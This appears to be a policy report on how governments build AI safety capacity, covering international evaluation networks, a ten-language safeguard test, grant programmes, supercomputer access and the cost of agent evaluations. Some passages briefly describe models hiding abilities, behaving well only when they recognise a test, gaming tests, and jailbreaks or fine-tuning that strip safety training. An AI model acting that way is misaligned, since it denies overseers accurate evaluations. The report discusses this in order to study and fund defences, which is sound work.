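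Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count organisations similar to Britain’s in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Their count seems high if it refers to the network, which has only eight member countries besides Britain, plus the EU.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name fits the work the members can agree on, because governments can agree on how to score a test even if they disagree about whether to regulate AI.

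But politics also affects measurement. The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) stated afterwards that the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Other members therefore need their own scientists to judge whether an American proposal is good science, good for American companies, or both.

The network completed its first guidance document around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators how to:

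- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- make results from different testers comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how people score them;
- get the model to perform at the level the test is meant to measure;
- keep proper logs and find errors in the test itself.

The number of attempts a model is allowed can change a result substantially. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives it ten. The first may report a success rate of 10% and the second 60% for the same model. A minister who saw only the two percentages might think the institutes disagreed about the danger, when they had measured different things.

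### A joint test in ten languages

Members have also tested models together. In an exercise led by Singapore, they examined whether safeguards that work in one language also work in others. They tested two openly released models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

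The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability, measured against the human reviewers, also varied. This second result has the wider consequences because institutes increasingly use AI to score tests that are too large for people to read. A country that relied on an AI judge in a language it handled badly could get a reassuring score for an unsafe model.

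The exercise also exposed problems in the method. A literal translation of an English prompt may refer to a crime, a document or a slang term that people in Kenya or India would not recognise, so the testers recommended adapting prompts to the local culture. They also wanted clearer instructions for human reviewers.

This kind of work is well suited to sharing because no one institute is likely to employ fluent testers in all ten languages, and each member needed to supply only its own. The models were openly released, so members didn't need a developer's permission to test them. But the results cover only two models and ordinary harms. They do not show whether a closed frontier model could help someone make a weapon, which most members have no means of testing.

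### Who may see the results

Governments share secret findings through more restricted channels. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they committed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The longer text, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes the use of "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

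Canada may therefore learn of a dangerous capability that AISI cannot disclose publicly. Kenya and Singapore belong to the same scientific network and get the same manual, but they are not in the alliance, so they have no equivalent way to receive such warnings.

A declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron promoted on 9 November 2026 may make more AI test results public. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results. Japan's prime minister offered her country's technical expertise. The French announcement had no timetable or penalties, so the directory may take a long time to fill. Once filled, it would help poorer countries most, since they have the fewest other ways to find out what testers have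 learned.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the agreement at Bletchley to support a shared account of the science. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the work. More than 100 experts contribute, and they, rather than governments, decide the content. An advisory panel includes people nominated by some 30 countries and by international organisations.

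The British government commissioned the report, and AISI provides its secretariat. Britain therefore pays at least part of the cost of a report that any government can use for free. Other governments have little reason to contribute once Britain has paid. A single British budget decision could end the arrangement.

The writers review existing research and do not test models themselves. Their review saves each country from employing specialists in biology, cyber-attacks, labour markets and machine learning to find out what scientists already know. The report is one of the few documents on AI safety with readers in both the African research community and Beijing. Segun and colleagues called it the gold standard in the field and adopted its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). The Beijing-AISI team and its partners cited it for evidence on AI-assisted cyber-attacks.

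Its African readers still had to supply the local evidence. Segun and colleagues added cases to the first category, including AI-altered audio during Kenya's 2022 election, hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. An international review can list election interference as a risk, but identifying which rumours are circulating in Nairobi, and in which language, requires local knowledge.

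### What a small state needs at home

A small state can borrow a large part of public sector AI capability without needing a supercomputer. It can read the international report, follow the network's guidance, use testing software that AISI gives away and study results that other institutes publish.

Local knowledge and authority are harder to share between countries. A foreign institute will not know how a country's benefits office uses a chatbot, whether the chatbot understands the country's second most common language, or whom to call when it starts giving dangerous advice. The institute also cannot order the office to switch the system off. Each government therefore needs at least a few people who can read a technical report critically and run a modest test, and an official with the power to act on what they find.

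Many governments have started with institutions rather than technical capacity. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information up to August 2026, so it may have missed work that governments keep confidential. The pattern is still plausible, because a ministry can create a committee in a month but needs much longer to build a competent testing team.

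*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a similar problem with imported laws. "Global Majority" here means countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Many governments model their AI laws on the EU's, but critics doubt that those rules suit countries with different economies and less capacity for enforcement. A parliament could copy the AI Act's power to test models but still lack specialists like the 40 in the Brussels safety unit. Okolo and Raji find that one Nigerian bill calls for risk assessments but lacks comprehensive technical specifications.

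They also point to problems that an AI budget alone cannot fix. In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and many of the best researchers move to richer countries. A national institute may therefore train people who then leave for London or San Francisco, unless its funding also pays for careers and equipment at home.

### A shared African institute

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. The other four points are policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable first, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual forum under the African Union. They found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data.

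Pooling would make the cost manageable. If the African Union's 55 members equally split the cost of a body with the same regular budget as the US centre, $10 million a year, each would pay about $182,000. That would scarcely pay for a national team with its own equipment in most countries, but the combined budget could support several dozen specialists. A shared institute could also test a model in Hausa or Kiswahili once for all the countries where people speak that language.

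Getting 55 governments to pay would be harder. Each would benefit from published tests whether it contributed or not, so the richer members or outside donors would probably have to start the funding. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is not binding, so it cannot make anyone contribute. A smaller group of willing countries could begin sooner and let others join later, much as the ten-member network did.

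Keeping the institute independent would be harder. Segun and colleagues count surveillance by governments among the main risks of AI in Africa, and those governments would own the institute. Its managers might find it easier to criticise an American chatbot than a police camera system that a member state had just bought. It would help to have public reports, secure funding and a scientific board that no single government could dismiss.

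Even with a good regional body, countries would still need their own staff. If the body found that a model gave wrong medical advice in Kiswahili, Kenya and Tanzania would each need someone who understood the finding and could warn hospitals.

### The cost of relying on others

Many other countries look to Britain for expertise, but in September 2026 it could not access some new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chairman that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

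Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy was either new or inconsistently applied.

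A country that relied on AISI's findings would have had no British test of Mythos 5.1 when the model came out. It could not have used American findings instead, because the US centre had stopped publishing its assessments in June. The two most obvious sources were unavailable at the same time, for reasons unrelated to the country relying on them.

Legal powers did not solve the problem. The AI Office had held its powers for a month when Mythos 5.1 appeared, yet de Zoete's account makes no exception for the EU. The AI Act applies to models that developers offer in the EU, so it gives the office little power over a model that a company reserves for selected partners in America.

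When British testing resumed in October, Narayan, the AI minister, was confident it would continue. But he conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

The episode is an argument for using several foreign sources and for keeping some ability to test at home. It is a weaker argument for a full frontier-testing institute in every capital, since one in Accra or Lima would also have been shut out and would have cost far more than reading AISI's reports. A small team can examine openly released models and buy the commercial version that local hospitals and ministries use. It won't learn what an unreleased model can do, but it can test in its own language without waiting for Washington to agree.

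## How do governments fund AI safety research outside their own institutes?

Most of the scientists who could answer a testing body's hardest questions work in universities, non-profit groups and companies. Governments pay for their research in five main ways: open grants, manager-led programmes with a fixed technical goal, prizes, research contracts, and funds shared with charities or companies.

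| Instrument | Who chooses the question | Who bears the cost of failure | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research grant | Researchers, within the funder's themes | Mostly the state | Months after the call, and later if the state pays in arrears |
| Manager-run programme | The manager | The state, though teams lose later funding if the goal changes | Weeks to months after applying |
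| Prize | The organiser | The entrants who do not win | After the work, often a year or more |
| Research contract | The buyer | The supplier at a fixed price, the state if it pays in advance | Usually months, because the buyer has to compare bids |
| Shared fund | Researchers, within themes the partners accept | The state and its partners | Months after the call |

Open grants suit questions that nobody knows how to answer, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, because they let many teams try different approaches. A manager is more useful when several teams have to build parts that fit together. A prize works only if the organiser can measure success cheaply and fairly, and a contract works only if the buyer can describe what it needs. A shared fund makes sense when charities or companies also want the answer and will help pay for the research.

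### AISI's open grants

The UK Government launched AISI's Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million for research on topics such as misuse, human oversight and failures in critical systems. Universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, so the fund has enough for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum.

Applicants proposed their own questions, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) had some influence over them. According to its *Grants* page, a staff member helped each shortlisted team revise its proposal. AISI also asked for research that would not happen without the grant, a property economists call additionality. This condition is sensible but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to claim that it needs the money.

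Official descriptions of the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund give different timelines for applications. The *Grants* page allows two to four weeks for shortlisting, typically two weeks to finish the full application and up to four weeks for a decision, or about ten weeks at most. This is consistent with DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, which says successful projects will be announced within 12 weeks. But the institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* entry on the government's grant-finding website allows up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the final decision, so an applicant could wait 24 weeks, plus the time needed to write the full proposal.

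The payment terms differ too. The *Grants* page lists monthly payments in arrears, while the grant-finding website lists payment at the end of the project, after AISI approves a final report. For a one-year project costing £200,000, a university would have to cover about £17,000 a month in the first case and might have to cover the whole £200,000 in the second. A large university can do that, but a small non-profit may not be able to. Payment on approval also moves some of the risk of failure from the state to the researchers.

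The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already run one grant scheme, for research on "systemic" safety, meaning what happens when hospitals, financial markets and transport come to depend on AI. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Granted AI, a commercial grant finder and not a strong source, also gives £4 million for the first phase, and £8.5 million for the whole programme. AISI has closed applications.

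Few grants of this kind are likely to matter much. *From investment to outcomes* (Chaytor and Gottlieb, 2026) quotes the National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, as finding that transformative impact usually comes from a small group of very successful projects. This is a reason to fund 25 different ideas and to avoid judging the scheme by its average project, but it also means that a fund of 25 could easily produce nothing important.

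Many other researchers depend on ordinary grants from UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), Britain's main public research funder. UKRI hopes to at least halve its processing times by 2031. As one step towards this, it is testing whether its own staff can reject weak applications before expert reviewers see them. However, staff who do not know AI safety might reject an unusual proposal that a specialist would have recognised as good.

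### The Alignment Project

AISI shared the cost of larger grants. On 30 July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems behave as intended, with more than £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies. This was already a large sum for the field. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is the largest charitable funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder.

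The AI Security Institute (AISI) set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for alignment research funding applications and promised the first decisions a week later, according to its *How to apply* page. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 23 weeks after the deadline.

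By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the 60 projects received all of the money. Some of the funding for research on AI developers' models came from the developers themselves. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also took part.

Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money did not influence how the fund chose projects. AISI used outside reviewers and a moderation board, which supports that claim. Companies could still influence later rounds by deciding whether to fund them, and the people running a fund might avoid projects that would embarrass companies whose money they hoped to receive. There is no evidence that this happened in the first round.

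The Alignment Project may not hold a second funding round soon. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round was due to open, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants to expect it in the summer. By August AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Such changes make it hard for researchers to plan. A professor needs about four years of funding to take on a doctoral student, and a laboratory that narrowly missed the first round may have moved to another subject before the next one opens.

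Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shares its costs with AI companies. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, it is an independent non-profit organisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute in kind, with computing, model credits, access and technical support. Scientists can use the credits to run expensive models, but the lab needs other funding for salaries.

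### One funded project: Scientist AI

One Alignment Project grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Ordinary language models learn from web text, in which a careful medical trial and an anonymous rumour may look similar. Scientist AI would keep track of where each text came from and how trustworthy it is. For example, from a forum post claiming that a drug cures cancer, it should learn that somebody made the claim, not that the drug works. LawZero hopes this will also stop Scientist AI from copying bad behaviour that people describe or display online.

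One part of the system proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, so a person can read the exchange and see why the checker rejected an idea. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system with no aims has less reason to deceive anyone.

The researchers still have to show that the readable exchange reflects what determines the answer, and that the system stays useful with so little agency. The grant is less than a year old, so it is too early to expect results. If the design works, AISI will have a safer system to compare with commercial ones. Even if it fails, other researchers will learn something about an approach that a developer with a product to sell might not have tried.

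Other funded projects are further from computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using economic theory to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether deliberately making it forget things would give people more control over it.

### Safeguarded AI: a programme with a manager

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue a technical goal. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's goal is to use AI to produce software and control systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety.

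Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, describes the parts of such a proof. Applied to an AI system that controls a power grid, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify what counts as safe, for example an upper limit on how much the controller may raise the probability of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
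3. An AI system searches for a certificate, a compact piece of mathematics which shows that the controller meets the limit.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate.

Finding a certificate may take a great deal of computing, but checking one takes much less, so people do not have to trust the AI system that found it. They still have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers left ice storms out of the model, the proof does not cover what the controller will do in one.

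The programme has changed direction sharply. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the method needed, and it paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, stopped the competition shortly before applications closed and explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Funding a dedicated team to develop those skills therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

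ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs. It then dropped a second planned competition, for uses of the method in physical systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the first phase of that work, which involved nine British teams. One team studied medicine supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses, which is useful preparation but not yet a proven safety method.

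The change shows why a government might want a manager rather than a committee. A committee that had already announced an £18 million competition would probably have completed it, and the public would have paid for skills that companies were about to develop. But when a director can change the plan, a team can do good work and still lose its chance of further funding.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme still accepts applications, now for cybersecurity. Teams use AI to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks the result. The November 2026 version of the programme's page gave a cut-off of 31 October, with decisions due by 30 November. ARIA may fund nobody in a given quarter. Funded work proceeds in eight-week stages.

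ARIA's freedom has critics. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, found that ARIA as a whole had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. By default, ARIA doesn't take shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. It replied that more than 80% of its money goes to teams based in Britain and that its contracts with foreign organisations protect British interests. The criticism is more about who gains from successful research than about the quality of the research. Safety research is useful mainly when other people use the results, so publishing it openly matters more than holding shares.

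The programme has also supported people whose expertise governments later needed. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who advises the EU AI Office on testing, leads a project on certifying AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* list still showed the project as active in September 2026.

### Prizes and contracts

Governments have seldom used large prizes for AI safety. The closest large example is the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military research agency that Britain modelled ARIA on. Teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws, and the winner received $4 million in August 2025. DARPA could run this as a contest because it could plant flaws in the software and count how many each system found. It also gave seven small companies $1 million each in advance because they could not otherwise have afforded to compete.

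Alignment research is harder to judge in a prize competition. Suppose a government offered £5 million for a method of detecting when models hide their abilities. The organisers would need a set of models known to do this, and entrants might produce a method that worked only on those models. Prizes therefore suit narrow parts of the problem, such as finding ways around a particular safeguard.

Contracts suit a public body that knows what research it needs. In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of general-purpose models, including their use for weapons and cyber-attacks, and loss of control. The office needed tests for rules it would soon enforce, so it could not let applicants choose the subject. The EU also funds AI research through open grants from Horizon Europe, its general research programme, which ends in 2027.

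Britain has a much larger contract scheme, but little of it clearly concerns safety so far. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* describes a £100 million competition with four subjects. One of them, set with the NCSC, is how organisations can manage the risks of AI agents. Because the government pays companies partly in advance and lets them keep the intellectual property, it bears much of the risk that a project fails, while the company keeps most of the gain if it succeeds.

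By December 2026 the scheme had grown to £180 million, which fits the £80 million techUK listed in the October Budget. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two winners. One will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other will try to make the government's AI computing cheaper. Neither contract is for safety research, but if the NCSC's challenge leads to a contract on AI agents, that one could be.

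### Programmes in the United States and Canada

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. It offered $20 million in grants, including charitable money from Open Philanthropy, for research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. The programme had deadlines in 2023 and early 2024, and outside scientists reviewed each proposal, as is usual at the NSF.

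A proposed U.S. rule would let political appointees, not scientific reviewers, choose which research the government funds, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Thousands of scientists have objected. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the change at a congressional hearing, arguing that too few grants now go to groundbreaking ideas. Under such a rule, scientists might reasonably worry about how an administration that promotes American models abroad would react to proposals to study those models' faults. At the hearing, members of Congress also asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, so even successful applicants may wait a long time for their money.

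Canada spends less and relies more on partners. Its AI safety institute joined the Alignment Project, as did CIFAR, through which the government pays university scientists. Joining can let a small institute support a large research programme without hiring staff to run it, although the institute has less control over which projects succeed.

### How much AI research concerns safety?

In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The data end before most of the programmes described here began. The estimate also counts papers rather than money, and papers differ greatly in cost and importance.

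Public spending is harder to estimate. Chaytor and Gottlieb report that UKRI could not analyse its spending on strategic subjects by algorithm until 2024. In the United States, the NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. If the $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems covered two years, that was $10 million a year, or about 1.4% of the NSF's AI spending. The true share spent on safety could be higher, because other grants may include safety work, or lower, because a charity paid part of the $20 million.

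The answer depends heavily on what counts as safety. The British programmes show how much:

| What counts as AI safety research | Programmes included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | Alignment Project | £27 million |
| Also misuse and effects on critical systems | Challenge Fund and systemic grants added | £40.5 million |
| Also mathematical proof of software and control systems | Safeguarded AI added | £99.5 million |

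The same grants add up to nearly four times as much under the widest definition of safety research as under the narrowest. The widest total includes some private money and covers several years, and it may count ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project twice. Safeguarded AI is the hardest programme to classify, because a proof that an AI-written program has no security flaw makes that program safer but does not show whether the model that wrote it would deceive its users. A government that reports a rising share of safety research should therefore publish its definition and keep it the same from year to year.

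These totals are small compared with the money for using AI in science. According to Kovac, Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the US government would spend $5 billion on this. The NSF, NASA and other agencies will fund research awards, scientific data sets and facilities with the money. The $5 billion is nearly 150 times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which Business Today converts to $34 million.

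The $5 billion pledge pays for scientists to use AI rather than for research on how it fails. It may also make safety grants scarcer, because the money will come from agencies that also fund other science, and total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

### Does safety research make AI more capable?

Some government-funded safety research could also help developers build more powerful models. Critics object that the public may then be paying to hasten the dangers it wants to reduce.

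One Alignment Project grant illustrates the problem. It funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result easier to predict and perhaps to steer towards safer behaviour. The researchers will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. Any developer could use such an improvement immediately, whereas the safety benefit depends on a further step that the researchers have yet to demonstrate.

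ARIA accepts that its work will have both effects. Dalrymple expected developers to use the programme's free tools to train models that are better at formal reasoning, and he called this a "win-win". Models that are better at writing proofs make the proof-checking tools more valuable. The tools also give more reliable feedback in training. A model can learn to write code that passes ten particular tests and fails on everything else, but it is less likely to get faulty code past a checker that requires a proof for every case.

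This reply is good when the new skill makes AI systems easier to check, as writing proofs does. It is less convincing for a better optimiser, which would improve a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. The objection would have applied more strongly to ARIA's cancelled £18 million strand than to the tools that replaced it, because the strand's purpose was to develop machine learning capabilities.

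Supporters can also argue that a £450,000 grant is tiny compared with a developer's own research budget, so it will rarely speed up a company by much, but it may fund a whole line of work in a small field like alignment. However, if a few results account for most of the impact of research, one of them could mainly help developers build stronger models.

A funder can ask whether a developer would pay for a project out of self-interest. If so, the grant is more likely to advance capabilities. Refusing to fund anything with a possible commercial use would exclude too much safety research, because a method that makes models more reliable will usually make them easier to sell.

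## How do public bodies obtain computing power and access to models?

Safety researchers need different amounts of computing power and model access depending on what they are studying. The simplest studies only put questions to a finished model. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the researchers need permission and money but no AI chips of their own.

Other studies need the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, its answers may not reveal this, but a researcher with the weights can look for signs of it in the model's internal calculations.

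That researcher also needs enough chips to hold the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The chips in Zenith, a new public supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, have 288 gigabytes of memory each, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*. The model would need at least four of these chips.

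Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. A team might train a model to hide an ability, check whether a test catches it, and then repeat the experiment with other ways of hiding it. Developers rarely share the weights of their best models, so outside teams mostly do this work on smaller or openly released ones. The results may not hold for the frontier models that worry governments most.

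### What an agent evaluation costs

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. The cost of an evaluation is the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each task, times the cost of the tokens the model reads and writes in one attempt.

Suppose a testing body gives an AI agent 100 tasks and lets it try each one ten times, which makes 1,000 runs. The agent works in steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record of the run, of which the model writes 500. The model rereads the whole record at every step, so by the 50th step it is reading 100,000 tokens.

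The table uses $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the list prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025. Newer models may cost more or less. Developers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so the last column applies a 90% discount to that text.

| Steps per run | Tokens read per run | Tokens written per run | Cost of 1,000 runs | Cost with the discount |
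|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | 25,000 | $13,375 | $2,350 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 50,000 | $51,750 | $7,200 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | 100,000 | $203,500 | $24,400 |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the cost, but making each run four times as long multiplies the cost by about 15, or by about ten with the discount. Testing bodies therefore pay more as agents take on longer work, even if prices stay the same.

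At full price, running the longest evaluation on ten models a year, with and without safeguards, would cost about $4.1 million. That is around 5% of AISI's £60 million budget but about 40% of the US centre's regular $10 million, and it covers only one set of tasks. The discount would reduce this to about $490,000. A body with little money has good reason to negotiate free or cheaper use of models from developers, although it then depends on them for another favour.

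### Britain's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers, public bodies and smaller companies free time on public supercomputers. Its best-known machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. More than 350 projects were running on it in January 2026, according to a minister's answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If all of them had shared the chips equally at once, each would have had about 16.

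In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government plans to spend more than £1 billion expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from 21 AI exaflops (quintillions of calculations per second) in 2025 to 420 by 2030. It intends to buy supercomputers and cloud computing. Much of the new capacity may arrive late in the decade, since the government expects annual investment to pass £300 million in 2029.

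Another answer on Parallel Parliament confirmed that in April 2026 AIRR had the same number of chips as at its launch the previous July. Zenith, which cost about £36 million, opened in June and replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine, among AIRR's systems. ServerNews reported at the opening that Zenith's full specifications were not yet public, so its contribution to the target is hard to judge.

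AIRR allocates time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip, for an hour. The table combines the terms in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the UK government's *AI open access call* and *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

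| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per project | Chips this would keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any sector, especially first-time users | Up to 10,000 in three months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | About 9 |
| AI open access call, closed July 2026 | Researchers and developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million in six or 12 months | 6 to 320 |
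| Sovereign AI | Companies that the state fund backs | Up to 1 million | About 114, if spread over a year |

A Gateway award would keep the trillion-weight model running on four Zenith chips for the full three months. That is enough for a modest study of an openly released model, but not to train a large one.

UKRI staff sort Gateway applications into three tiers. They allocate computing time to the top tier first, using a partial lottery if necessary and favouring newcomers, and may then draw from the middle tier. A lottery is sensible for choosing among similar small requests, because ranking them precisely would take more effort than the awards justify. For the open access call, which offered up to 8 million hours (about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year), applicants had to review one another's proposals.

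That call's priority areas were fusion energy, materials science, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, and did not include AI safety. A safety team could have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which included new algorithms. The Gateway guidance is a better fit for safety research because it mentions algorithms that resist attack or detect bias. Gateway is therefore the easiest public computing for a safety researcher to get, but it is also the smallest award.

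Non-profit evaluators face a further obstacle. Under British subsidy rules, computing time can make up at most 70% of the cost of a feasibility study by a small organisation, though universities are exempt. A small non-profit that received computing worth £70,000 would have to find £30,000 for the rest of the project.

AISI does not have to compete through these routes, because the roadmap guarantees it a dedicated track for evaluations, attacks on safeguards and research on frontier risks. AISI can decide how to use its share. The guarantee does not specify a number of chips or hours, so nobody outside government can tell whether it covers a few experiments or a large research programme.

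The guarantee was also made when one department, DSIT, was responsible for both AISI and AIRR. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, while the new business and science department makes AIRR's allocation decisions with UKRI. A published minimum would help AISI if the two departments disagreed. AIRR can pause other users' projects for urgent national needs, which might help AISI in an emergency but would not support a study that has to run for months.

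### American, European and commercial systems

The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. It has operated as a pilot since 2024. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law, but MeriTalk reported in January 2026 that the bill had been stuck in committee since March 2025.

The US government is building supercomputers for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. The first, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. According to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026), it has more than 4,000 GPUs, with half its computing hours reserved for the mission and the rest for sale. A safety researcher with a grant might be able to buy some of the remaining time.

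The EU's AI factories combine public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and start-ups use them. EuroHPC, a European supercomputing partnership, chose the French state-owned company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for one new machine, LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Britain belongs to EuroHPC, so British researchers can use some of this capacity.

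Commercial computing sites are much larger than public ones. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* describes Sunrise, a £45 million British public machine that uses 1.4 megawatts and delivers almost 7 exaflops. It also mentions an AI cloud that CoreWeave is building in Scotland with 500 megawatts of power, more than 350 times as much as Sunrise uses.

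The 420 exaflops planned for AIRR would need only about 87 megawatts at Sunrise's efficiency, roughly a sixth of the CoreWeave site's power. The comparison is rough because newer chips use less power per calculation and operators count exaflops differently. Still, a government cannot train models comparable to frontier models on machines of this size, so it will have to use the developers' models if it wants to study them.

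### What access agreements cover

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to the company's internal records.

| What testers receive | What they can find out | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The version on sale | What customers can get the model to do | Skills that the safeguards block |
| A version without safeguards | How well the model performs dangerous tasks | Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
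| Permission to train the model further | How easily an attacker could remove its safety training | How the developer trained it in the first place |
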